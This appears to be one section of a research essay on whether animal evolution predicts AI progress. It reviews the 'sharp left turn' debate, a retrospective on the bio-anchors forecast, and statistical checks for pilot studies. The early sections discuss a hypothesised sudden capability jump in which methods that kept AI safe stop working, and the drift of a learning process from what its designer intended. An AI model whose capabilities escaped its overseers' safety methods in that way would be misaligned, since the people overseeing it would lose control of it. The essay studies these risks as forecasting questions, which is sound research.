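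The trajectories compared so far describe minds. A match between them wouldn't show that the search processes that produced those minds are alike, and any further abilities would have to come from those processes. The usual evidence for a sudden jump in intelligence, such as the Moon landing, concerns what minds have achieved. Achievements can grow quickly while minds barely change, since people 100,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today.

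### The case for using evolution

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it did so without foresight, by keeping whatever happened to reproduce. People who take evolution seriously as a guide argue that engineers should be able to do the same, perhaps faster, because they can plan, copy one another's work and study the finished product. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, defined the goal as systems that can learn almost any task people can, including scientific and military ones. This argument is about feasibility and gives no date. If engineers had to match all the computation in evolution, they would need more than a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, according to an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited in *Evolutionary argument for human-level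 AI*.

Some people also cite human evolution to argue that AI capabilities could grow suddenly. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, predicted in 2022 that some AI system would start to generalize well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in most of what it could then do. He points out that people reached the Moon without their ancestors having been selected for rocket engineering. He called the predicted change a *sharp left turn*, meaning a sudden jump in capabilities across many fields, during which the methods that had kept earlier systems safe stop working.

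The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we should expect such breadth because wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions in every field. A process that corrects wrong predictions therefore pushes minds towards the same general reasoning skill. This is the strongest part of the case because it would apply to any learning system, even if AI training doesn't closely resemble natural selection.

### Engineers in place of natural selection

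In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, gives three conditions that the analogy requires. An automated outer search would have to find the inner algorithm, do most of the design work, and produce something that is intelligent without the outer search still running. Human brains meet all three conditions, including the last, since people can solve hard problems without further evolution. Byrnes expected AGI to meet at most two of them.

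His main reason is that people have always written learning algorithms themselves. Automated search suits extremely complicated algorithms that take little compute to run, such as one that recognises a truck from any angle, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute but are based on fairly simple principles. The Wright brothers likewise borrowed ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves rather than evolving it over generations.

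Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, and an animal's lifetime of learning with a training run. The engineers are then the only counterpart to natural selection. This comparison fits language models reasonably well, because people wrote the training code and training set the billions of parameters, which nobody can easily read.

The two searches also use information differently. Natural selection depends on little more than how many offspring an animal leaves, while a training algorithm calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, then adjusts them all at once.

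For a forecaster, the choice of goals is probably the bigger problem. If engineers take the place of evolution in the comparison, the next ability AI gains depends on what they decide to build, and they base that decision on money, available data and what their competitors are doing. Fluent language arrived before reliable robotic hands partly because developers had so much text. Commercial pressures and available data didn't shape animal evolution, so its later stages can't be used to predict what companies will want next.

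### Pope's argument about culture

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities jumped but argues that the cause doesn't apply to AI. His essay shared a first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest for essays on AI.

In most species, he argues, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes over a billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture let human ancestors keep some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived each generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. That figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows how a brain's update compares in size with a generation of selection. But a much smaller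 ratio could still explain a sudden jump.

AI developers don't discard learning on that scale. They put most of their computation into one large training run, and the resulting model keeps what it learned and can be copied. While developing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its performance from test models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Developers have no huge amount of discarded learning that a small change could preserve. To repeat the human jump for the same reason, a developer would have to build an inner learner that does billions of times more optimization than the outer search, and leave it unsupervised.

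Pope thinks fast progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He argues that forecasters should judge both possibilities from evidence about AI.

### Where Byrnes and Pope part

The strongest published reply is Byrnes (2025), *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, partly because Byrnes concedes that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons. But he thinks Pope has described only one of three things that human culture does. People generate ideas and pass them on, select the better ones, and keep building on those without any obvious limit. Pope's argument covers the passing on, which language models do well.

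Byrnes asks readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. They can do this because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and each result permanently changes what they know. In January 2025 he wrote that publicly available models did not select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever the model works out is lost unless someone trains a model on it.

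He also noted then that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. AI has since proved several. This doesn't refute his argument, which concerns fields such as law, military strategy and running a business. He had already pointed out that software can check mathematical proofs perfectly, and these fields have no equivalent check. In November, METR found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, which suggests that the weakness he described remains.

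Pope and Byrnes agree that culture drove the human jump, but disagree about how much of culture AI already has. On Pope's view, AI developers have already had the benefit that culture gave people, while on Byrnes's view most of it is still to come, though he expects it to arrive more gradually than in a single training run. A fairly direct test, requiring no evidence from animals, would be to give a group of AI agents a subject in which no program can grade their work, provide no new human data, and see whether they keep improving.

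Byrnes replaces natural selection with a fictional designer named Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, and leaves. She returns to find contraceptives, video games and ice cream. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* takes the lesson to be that the longer a learning process runs without close feedback, the further it can drift from what its designer expected. That may be a useful warning, but forecasters can't use it to predict which abilities will appear or when.

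### Weak evidence or none

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that evolution provides at least some evidence. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had mostly tried to maximize their number of descendants, he argues, everyone would have found this reassuring about AI. If that history would have lowered the estimated risk, the actual history, being the opposite, must raise it at least a little.

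Pope replied that the human jump was almost certain to happen whether or not minds in general tend to jump, given what culture did. An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses favours neither. His reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on how sure he is about culture. Take someone who gives a 20% chance to a general tendency for minds to improve suddenly, and who thinks such a tendency would certainly have produced the human jump:

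| Chance that culture alone would have produced the jump | Revised chance of a general tendency |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

Certainty that culture caused the jump in human abilities seems unjustified, because many animals learn from one another without accumulating technology, and researchers still disagree about what was different in human ancestors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested another explanation, that selection began to favour intelligence strongly only late in the human line. Both explanations attribute the jump to particular causes, so a figure near the top of the table looks more reasonable than one near the bottom. Evolution is therefore weak evidence for sudden AI progress, and much weaker than direct evidence from AI systems.

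### What observers can infer from their own existence

The argument that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, because evolution produced it without foresight, also faces an *observation selection effect*, which Shulman and Bostrom analysed in 2012. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Suppose a universe has a million planets like Earth, and intelligent life evolves on either 1,000 of them or only one. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so finding it on one's own planet can't by itself show which case is real.

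Whether any of the original argument survives depends on a disputed rule about how observers should reason. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Both versions then predict what people see, so they learn nothing about difficulty. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked from all possible observers. Because the first version has 1,000 times as many inhabited planets, its probability relative to the second rises by a factor of 1,000. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can therefore keep the original argument largely intact.

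The effect weakens any claim about how hard the steps to human intelligence were, including the use of the evolution anchor as an upper limit, but not the claim that intelligence is physically possible. It also weakens inferences from timing. If several very improbable steps all had to happen before a planet became uninhabitable, then on the few planets where they did, the steps would tend to be evenly spaced, however much they differed in difficulty. A short gap before language is therefore poor evidence that language was easy to evolve.

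Convergent evolution helps because human existence did not depend on other animals, such as octopuses, becoming intelligent. The simplest way to correct for our dependence on the human line is to leave it out of the count. Suppose that ten lineages could have evolved some ability and three did, including the human one. Two of the other nine succeeded, so the fair estimate is 22%. If only the human line succeeded, the count is zero out of nine, which is consistent with any chance from almost zero to about 28%.

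Octopuses are better evidence than birds that intelligence can evolve without extraordinary luck. Birds and mammals inherited a vertebrate brain from an ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago, so the intelligence they later evolved separately shows only that a vertebrate brain can develop further without such luck. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived perhaps 600 million years ago and had a much simpler nervous system. If memory for specific past events evolved separately in birds, mammals and octopuses, as Bennett thinks, it probably isn't hard to evolve from a nervous system that simple.

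Convergence gives no evidence about developments that happened only once. Complex language and technology that builds up over generations appear only in the human lineage, and they are the later developments a forecaster would most want to project onto AI.

### How the biological anchors forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 report is the most detailed forecast of AI based on biology. She estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take and when someone could afford it. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) gives her main results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040. When Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

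Alexander finds that the basic approach of Cotra's 2020 forecast held up well. Much of the progress since then came from more computation, as she assumed, and she was roughly right about spending and the falling price of computing. Her main error was in *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected training to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. *Effective compute*, which combines more computation with better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap.

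Cotra relied mainly on a study of the computation needed to match the AlexNet image classifier. That requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because she reasoned that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than something as broad as transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error. The rest came from the choice of task, because later research showed much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

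The biological estimates contributed little to the error in the forecast date. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, with a median forecast of 2043. John Crox later put measured and projected growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander adds that the result barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days.

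A simple calculation shows why. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists the computation that Cotra's anchors required. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 and holding growth constant gives:

| Anchor | FLOP required | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10<sup>27</sup> | 6 | 3 |
| Brain-sized network, lowest version | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15 | 8 |
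| Human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 17 | 9 |
| Brain-sized network, highest version | 10<sup>37</sup> | 24 | 13 |
| All of evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 31 | 17 |

Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own dates were later, and on the evolution anchor her probability didn't reach 50% until about 2090. But the table shows that the biological estimates matter less when growth is fast. The highest anchor is 100 trillion times the lowest, yet at the measured rate effective compute would grow by that factor in about 14 years. At that rate, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only one year.

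The same calculation gives a rough test of the lowest anchor, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Effective compute would have passed it around 2023, and AI is still not transformative in Cotra's sense, so that estimate looks too low. Effective compute would reach the middle anchors between about 2028 and 2033. Until then, Crox's date of 2030 agrees only with other people's forecasts, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an observed event.

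Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, and noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away too. He expected AI sooner, partly because people would find new methods if the existing ones were too slow. He was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but Alexander thinks that no such new method has appeared yet and that deep learning progressed faster than Cotra expected.

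Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up and trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. This was one of his more specific guesses, and it now looks wrong, since later models built on that design prove famous conjectures. This isn't an exact test of his guess, though, because developers have added other kinds of training.

Cotra partly answered the objection that AI might arrive by some other route. Once one route becomes affordable, she argued, somebody will take it or a cheaper one, so her dates could serve as a soft upper limit. AI arriving early would hardly count against her forecast if it is read that way. But she also called her probabilities a rough central estimate, and by that standard 2052 now looks about 20 years too late.

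The blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the real fault. He complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two crude inputs, but he mainly meant the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticized her for giving such inputs single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. It had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast as of early 2026.

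None of this establishes a track record for forecasting AI from the order in which animal abilities evolved. Cotra used the size of the human brain and genome and the total computation in evolution, but not the order in which abilities appeared. Moravec did use that order, and he was more wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities than about the dates.

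## Inconclusive results and the checks that detect them early

A match between animal evolution and AI progress would have different implications for forecasting than a mismatch, but McCaslin saw a decent chance that her project would establish neither. She expected many of the problems to appear early, while she could still change the project or abandon it. She would first run the pilot tests mentioned in the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up, each lasting several hours, and then choose between her ideas by importance, tractability and how few other people were working on them. She didn't specify what result would make her stop.

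Rules for stopping are useful because people easily mistake an inconclusive result for a finding. For example, AI Impacts' study of parrots and monkeys found no overall advantage for birds or primates, but it compared only two species from each group, which is too few to show that the groups are equally intelligent.

### Match, mismatch or unresolved

Before looking at the data, a researcher decides what counts as a match, for example a tau of at least 0.7. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values compatible with the data. The result is a match if the whole interval is above 0.7, a mismatch if the whole interval is below 0.7, and unresolved if the interval includes values on both sides. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) describes the same approach for psychology experiments.

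The threshold must be higher than the score that prerequisites alone would produce. In the eight-ability example, that score averages 0.48 if steering and associative learning have to come first, so a researcher who set the threshold at 0.3 would often declare a match just because of those two prerequisites.

The eight abilities scored 0.76, but the interval around that score is very wide. A standard approximation first converts tau to another scale:

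z = ½ ln((1 + tau)/(1 − tau))

On this scale, the standard error for n abilities is about √(0.437/(n − 4)). A tau of 0.76 becomes a z of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.33, and converting the interval back to tau gives 0.33 to 0.93. The verdict is therefore unresolved, even though 0.76 is above the threshold. The approximation is rough for so few abilities, and it wrongly treats them as a random sample of all the abilities that could have been compared.

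With a threshold of 0.7, a clear verdict requires these scores:

| Abilities compared | Mismatch if tau is below | Match if tau is above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With eight abilities, almost any plausible score leaves the question open.

### Why finding no difference doesn't show similarity

A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are alike, though researchers often conclude that it does. In an example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, 15 people who carried heavy boxes have an average mood score of 4.55, and 15 who didn't have an average of 4.87. The difference isn't significant, but its 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. If half a point is enough to matter, the data don't rule out a difference that matters, because the interval extends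 past −0.5.

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two groups differ by enough to matter, and the data have to show otherwise. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, here 0.5, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out differences below −0.5 and the other to rule out differences above 0.5. The groups count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. With 15 people in each group, one fails. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the interval shrinks to between −0.50 and −0.14, and both tests narrowly succeed. The difference is then statistically significant but too small to matter. Two trajectories could likewise match without being identical.

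The same problem affects scaling exponents. In the earlier example of measurement error, the true exponent for animals could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.78, while the estimate for AI was 0.495. The difference could therefore be between about −0.12 and 0.29, which includes zero, so an ordinary test would show no significant difference. But if the researcher had decided that exponents match when they differ by at most 0.1, the comparison would be unresolved.

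Even a result that is far from significant may provide little evidence about whether an effect exists. Dienes describes simulated experiments that each had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. One run gave a p-value of 0.028, which is significant at the usual 5% level, and an exact repeat gave 0.817. Inconclusive results are also common in practice. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* found that only about a fifth of non-significant findings supported the claim of no effect, while nearly two thirds supported neither an effect nor its absence.

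### How many abilities the comparison needs

A less demanding test asks only whether the two orders agree more than random orders would. In a two-sided 5% test, the agreement has to be so strong that chance would produce it at most 2.5% of the time. The other 2.5% covers strongly reversed orders. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient* gives the minimum scores:

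| Abilities | Minimum tau | Pairs that can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 5 of 28 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 64 of 190 |

A comparison of five abilities passes only if the two orders are identical. Of the 120 possible orders, one has no reversed pairs and four have just one, so the chance of getting at most one reversed pair by luck is 4.2%, which is too high to pass. A comparison of four abilities can never pass, because even a perfect match has the same 4.2% chance (1 in 24) of happening by luck.

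Passing this test is much weaker evidence than a match. With 20 abilities, a third of the pairs can be in the wrong order.

Prerequisites make the test harder to pass. If no ability is a prerequisite for another, the eight-ability example can pass with up to four of its 25 ordered pairs reversed. If steering and associative learning have to come first, it can pass with at most one reversed. The example has three reversed pairs, so it passes only in the first case.

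*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2021), in *A simple consistent Bayes factor for testing the Kendall rank correlation coefficient*, quote a formula for the number of abilities that gives an 80% chance in a two-sided 5% test:

n = 4 + 0.437 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/(z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>0</sub>))<sup>2</sup>

Here z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>0</sub> are the converted values of the true tau and the baseline. If the true tau is 0.76, eight abilities are enough to distinguish it from zero, but distinguishing it from a baseline of 0.48 takes 20. Bennett proposes only 13 hypotheses, so even his full list would probably be too short.

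A researcher could reach 20 by dividing abilities more finely, but this adds little if the new entries share an origin. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that for traits an animal either has or lacks, the effective number of observations can't exceed the number of independent evolutionary changes, however many species researchers study. The eight abilities appear at only five branching points. If a single brain change at each point produced all the abilities that appear there, the animal record contains only five independent events, which have to be in exactly the right order to pass even the test against randomness.

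Uncertain dates also increase the number of abilities needed. If each pair has a 10% chance of being in the wrong order because of a dating error, tau shrinks by a fifth on average, so a true tau of 0.8 appears as 0.64 and a baseline of 0.48 appears as 0.38. Because these values are closer together, distinguishing them takes 32 abilities instead of 15.

### Weighing the eight abilities with a Bayes factor

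A *Bayes factor* measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. By the convention Dienes follows, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for the first hypothesis, one below 1/3 is substantial evidence for the second, and anything in between is weak evidence. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the claim that animals and AI share no order beyond what prerequisites impose.

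The researcher has to specify what each hypothesis predicts. One hypothesis might be that steering and associative learning have to come first and that a common cause also makes an ordering half as likely for each additional reversed pair. The average score would then be 0.78, close to the 0.76 in the example. The probability of exactly three reversed pairs is 18% under this hypothesis and 6.7% with the two prerequisites alone, so the Bayes factor is 2.7. This is weak evidence for a common cause, and the factor stays below 3 however strong the common cause's influence is assumed to be.

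The result is very sensitive to the other assumptions. Without prerequisites, the factor would be 29. The date of the first machine to simulate choices is also debatable. If the two prerequisites stay but Sutton's Dyna system replaces Samuel's checkers program as that machine, only one pair is reversed and the factor rises to 11, which changes the evidence from weak to substantial.

Zhang and colleagues' formula can compute Bayes factors for tau in a spreadsheet, but it relies on a large-sample approximation. As printed, it also subtracts the baseline tau from a sum over all pairs, which is on a different scale. For a short list, counting the possible orderings directly is safer.

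### Rules for stopping

Medical researchers often use small pilot studies to decide whether a large trial is worth running. They set *progression criteria*, rules for how the pilot's results will affect that decision. *Consolidated guidance for behavioral intervention pilot and feasibility studies* recommends setting the criteria in advance and basing them on earlier research or a sound rationale.

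A single cut-off is risky because a pilot can miss it by chance. If a table is really 45% full, a sample of 100 cells could easily be anywhere from 35% to 55% full. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* therefore favours a traffic-light system, in which green means no concern, amber means a problem that needs attention and red means a major problem that may have no remedy.

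*Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* shows how such a system works. The researchers wanted more than 40% of screened patients to be eligible, but 39% were, which counted as amber. Only 11% of eligible patients agreed to random assignment, which counted as red because it was below 20%. The researchers couldn't assess another criterion because caregivers had returned too few logs. Rules should specify in advance what happens when a criterion can't be assessed.

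Researchers also need a rule for combining the checks. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* describes the simple option of going ahead only if every estimate exceeds its threshold. Under this rule, a sound project with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the five checks has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Amber results should therefore lead researchers to change the project rather than halt it.

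Five checks would cover the main ways a comparison of animals and AI could end inconclusively. The costs and cut-offs below are rough suggestions that researchers should adjust before starting.

| Check | Input | Method | Cost | Stop or change the plan if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would any verdict change a decision? | A list of decisions and who makes them | Write down the choice each verdict would lead to | 2 hours | Every verdict leads to the same choice |
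| Is the table full enough? | 10 species and 10 behaviours | Search for all 100 combinations and count what each pair of species shares | 1 to 2 days | A typical pair shares fewer than 2 behaviours |
| Do raters agree on complexity? | 50 short descriptions and 2 raters | Cohen's kappa | Half a day each | Kappa is below 0.4 after one revision of the instructions |
| Is the spread larger than the error? | Independent estimates for 10 species and 10 AI models | Compare the variances on a logarithmic scale | 1 day | Error makes up more than half of the observed variance |
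| Does the method recover a known answer? | Simulated trajectories with realistic gaps and errors | Count how often each verdict is right | 1 to 2 days | It finds false matches more than 5% of the time, or misses more than half of the true ones |

The whole sequence takes about a week, compared with several hours for McCaslin's. The check on decisions comes first, so the project could end in an afternoon.

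### Would any verdict change a decision?

The forecaster in the previous section initially gives a 15% chance (half of 30%) that the later order of evolution is a guide to AI. A match would raise this to about 37%, a clear mismatch would lower it to about 2%, and an unresolved result would leave it near 15%.

Suppose an organization would change which dangers it prepares for first only if that chance rose above 50%. No verdict from the study could raise it that high, so the organization has no reason to pay for the study. If its cut-off were 25%, a match would change its plans and the study might be worth the money. The researcher should ask the decision-makers whether any verdict would change their plans, since it is easy to imagine that somebody else will find a result useful.

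### Is the table full enough?

The researcher makes a table with a row for each species and a column for each behaviour. They fill a cell only when a published study shows whether the species performs that behaviour, and leave it empty if there are no reports.

A table of behaviours by species with many empty cells contains less usable information than it seems to. If 30% of the cells are filled at random, the chance that two species both have an entry for a given behaviour is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With ten behaviours, a pair of species has entries for the same behaviour in 0.9 cases on average, and 39% of pairs have no such overlap. To raise the average to five, about 71% of the cells would have to be filled.

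Gaps in real data aren't random. For example, researchers might have studied three of the ten behaviours in every species and the other seven in none. The table would still be 30% full, but every pair of species could be compared only on the same three behaviours. The researcher should count the behaviours with data for both species in each pair instead of relying on the overall percentage.

The closest published parallel is a study of plants. In *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*, Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr (2025) used ChatGPT 4o to fill in a table of 51 physical characteristics for 945 groups of Australian daisies. The finished table was 51.1% empty, even though botanists had written the source descriptions to record such characteristics. A table of animal behaviour would probably be emptier, because people who study how a species forages have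 no particular reason to report how it navigates.

### What AI can and can't speed up

Language models can reduce the time it takes to fill such a table. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people took an average of 36 minutes to extract the data from a paper. The model took 27 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes checking its work. At those rates, 20 papers would take 12 hours by hand but about four and a half with the model, close to the length of the pilot McCaslin had in mind.

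The saving may be smaller than that. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomized trial in which AI assistance saved an average of 7.9 minutes per task, or 23%. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. If five minutes is the smallest saving that matters, this result is also inconclusive.

Language models answer questions about papers much less accurately when the questions require judgement. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, gave four leading models 22 questions about each of 91 papers. The models were right 89% to 93% of the time on simple categories, but 3% to 16% of the time on questions that required judgement or information from several parts of a paper. The low figures overstate the problem, because an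 answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' answer exactly, and the models' extended reasoning modes were off. Still, a model is more likely to be right about whether a paper reports tool use than about how complex the tool use was.

The format of the question also matters. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-5.0 agreed with people on 84% of questions with a single correct option, but on only 66% of those where several options could apply. Several options could also apply when asking which of ten behaviours a paper reports, so ten separate yes-or-no questions would probably work better.

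Omissions are the most damaging errors for this project. Keck, Broadbent and Altermatt (2026), in *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature*, used GPT-4o to find reports of one species eating, infecting or otherwise affecting another in 83,910 papers, for about $582. In a random sample of paragraphs, 89.5% of the interactions it extracted were correct, but it found only 70% of the interactions described. At that rate, a table that should be 30% full would be 21% full, and the average number of behaviours recorded for both species in a pair, out of ten, would fall from 0.9 to 0.44.

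Running the extraction twice would recover some of the omissions. When Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr repeated part of theirs with the same model, 16.7% of the cells with data in either run had data in only one. Using two different models also helps, though they can make the same mistakes. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, found that both models were fully correct on 82% of 384 items, at a total cost of $3.22. They report that at least one model was fully correct on 95%, but the counts in their results add up to 88%. On another 7% of items, both answers were only partly correct, so a person who checked only the items where the models disagreed could have missed most of those errors.

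A person should also choose the papers. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, found that AI agents searching for literature by themselves missed references or invented them. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But no model can extract observations that nobody made, and people, livestock and disease-causing microbes dominate Keck and colleagues' results because scientists have studied those most.

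### Do two raters grade complexity alike?

McCaslin's plan requires someone to grade tasks by complexity. If two people grade the same task description differently, a plot of the grades reflects who did the grading.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters grade 50 descriptions as simple, intermediate or complex, and agree on 35, or 70%. If each rater calls 50% of the descriptions simple, 30% intermediate and 20% complex, they would agree on 38% by chance. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.52. This is moderate agreement on the scale Sulaimanov and colleagues use, where 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. With only 50 descriptions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.72, so a researcher who gets this result should have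 more descriptions graded before relying on it.

High raw agreement can be misleading. If two raters each call 90% of the descriptions simple, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

The researcher should calculate kappa separately for animal behaviours and AI tasks. Otherwise, two raters who both assume that anything a computer does is complex could agree well overall while disagreeing about which AI tasks are harder. The descriptions should also hide whether an animal or a machine did the task, as McCaslin's summaries disguised the species. Hiding this is easy when the task is finding a route through a maze, but nearly impossible when it is translating French. If the raters still disagree after the researcher clarifies the instructions once, the researcher should drop the grades and record only whether each system passes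 a fixed test.

### Is the spread larger than the error?

Random error in a scaling variable flattens the slope by the amount given in the earlier formula. To gauge the size of this error, the researcher needs to compare at least two independent estimates of the variable for some of the species.

Suppose the true neuron counts in a sample typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. Error then makes up about 8% of the observed variance, and the slope is about 8% too low. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, error makes up half of the observed variance, and the slope is half what it should be.

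Neuron counts would probably pass this check. Brain compute estimates might pass if most of their error is the same for every species. Selection pressure would fail because, without independent estimates, nobody can tell how large the error is. A researcher could learn this in an hour and leave selection pressure out.

### Does the method recover a known answer?

The last check tests the analysis on invented data. The researcher creates sets of animal and AI trajectories, some with a common cause and some with only prerequisites in common. They then delete as many cells as are missing from the real table, add realistic dating errors, and run the planned analysis to see whether it reaches the right conclusion for each set.

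Evolutionary biologists have learned from this kind of test that standard methods can find patterns that aren't there. *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2021) gives the example of hair and mammary glands, which each evolved only once in mammals. There is therefore no repeated pattern to show that the two evolve together, yet researchers using a common model would conclude that they do. *The Community Coevolution Model with Application to the Study of Evolutionary Relationships* reports a test on 100 simulated family trees, of 100 species each, in which two genes appeared together just once. The method still found a significant association, though a weaker one than for genes that had appeared together repeatedly.

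The eight-ability example is small enough to check by counting. With the two prerequisites, a rule that allows three reversed pairs gives false matches 13% of the time, and a rule that allows only one does so 2.2% of the time. But if each reversed pair makes an ordering half as likely, as in the Bayes factor calculation, the stricter rule detects only 30% of the true matches. The example therefore fails this check under either rule, even with a complete table and perfect dates.

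### When to continue, narrow the question or stop

*Guidance for conducting feasibility and pilot studies for implementation trials* lists four possible outcomes of a pilot: stop, continue with changes, continue unchanged but monitor closely, and continue unchanged. If no result would change a decision, the researcher should stop, because better data wouldn't help. If one of the other checks fails, that is a reason to try a narrower question first.

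McCaslin's original design would probably need narrowing, because it includes little-studied organisms and variables that are hard to estimate. A narrower project could compare only the order of abilities, which requires no scaling variable. Another could study only how performance on one task rises with neuron count in perching birds, since researchers have already given several species the same puzzles. The researcher should choose the narrower question before seeing which version produces a match, and then repeat the simulation, because the smaller dataset may no longer be enough for a conclusive result.

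The study is worth continuing if the simulation shows that the data researchers can realistically collect would usually settle the question. If the full study were still inconclusive, that would be bad luck, and the researcher could calculate how much more data would resolve it. If it would take 20 abilities and the literature has usable dates for only 12, the researcher should stop and publish the table so that nobody has to rebuild it.
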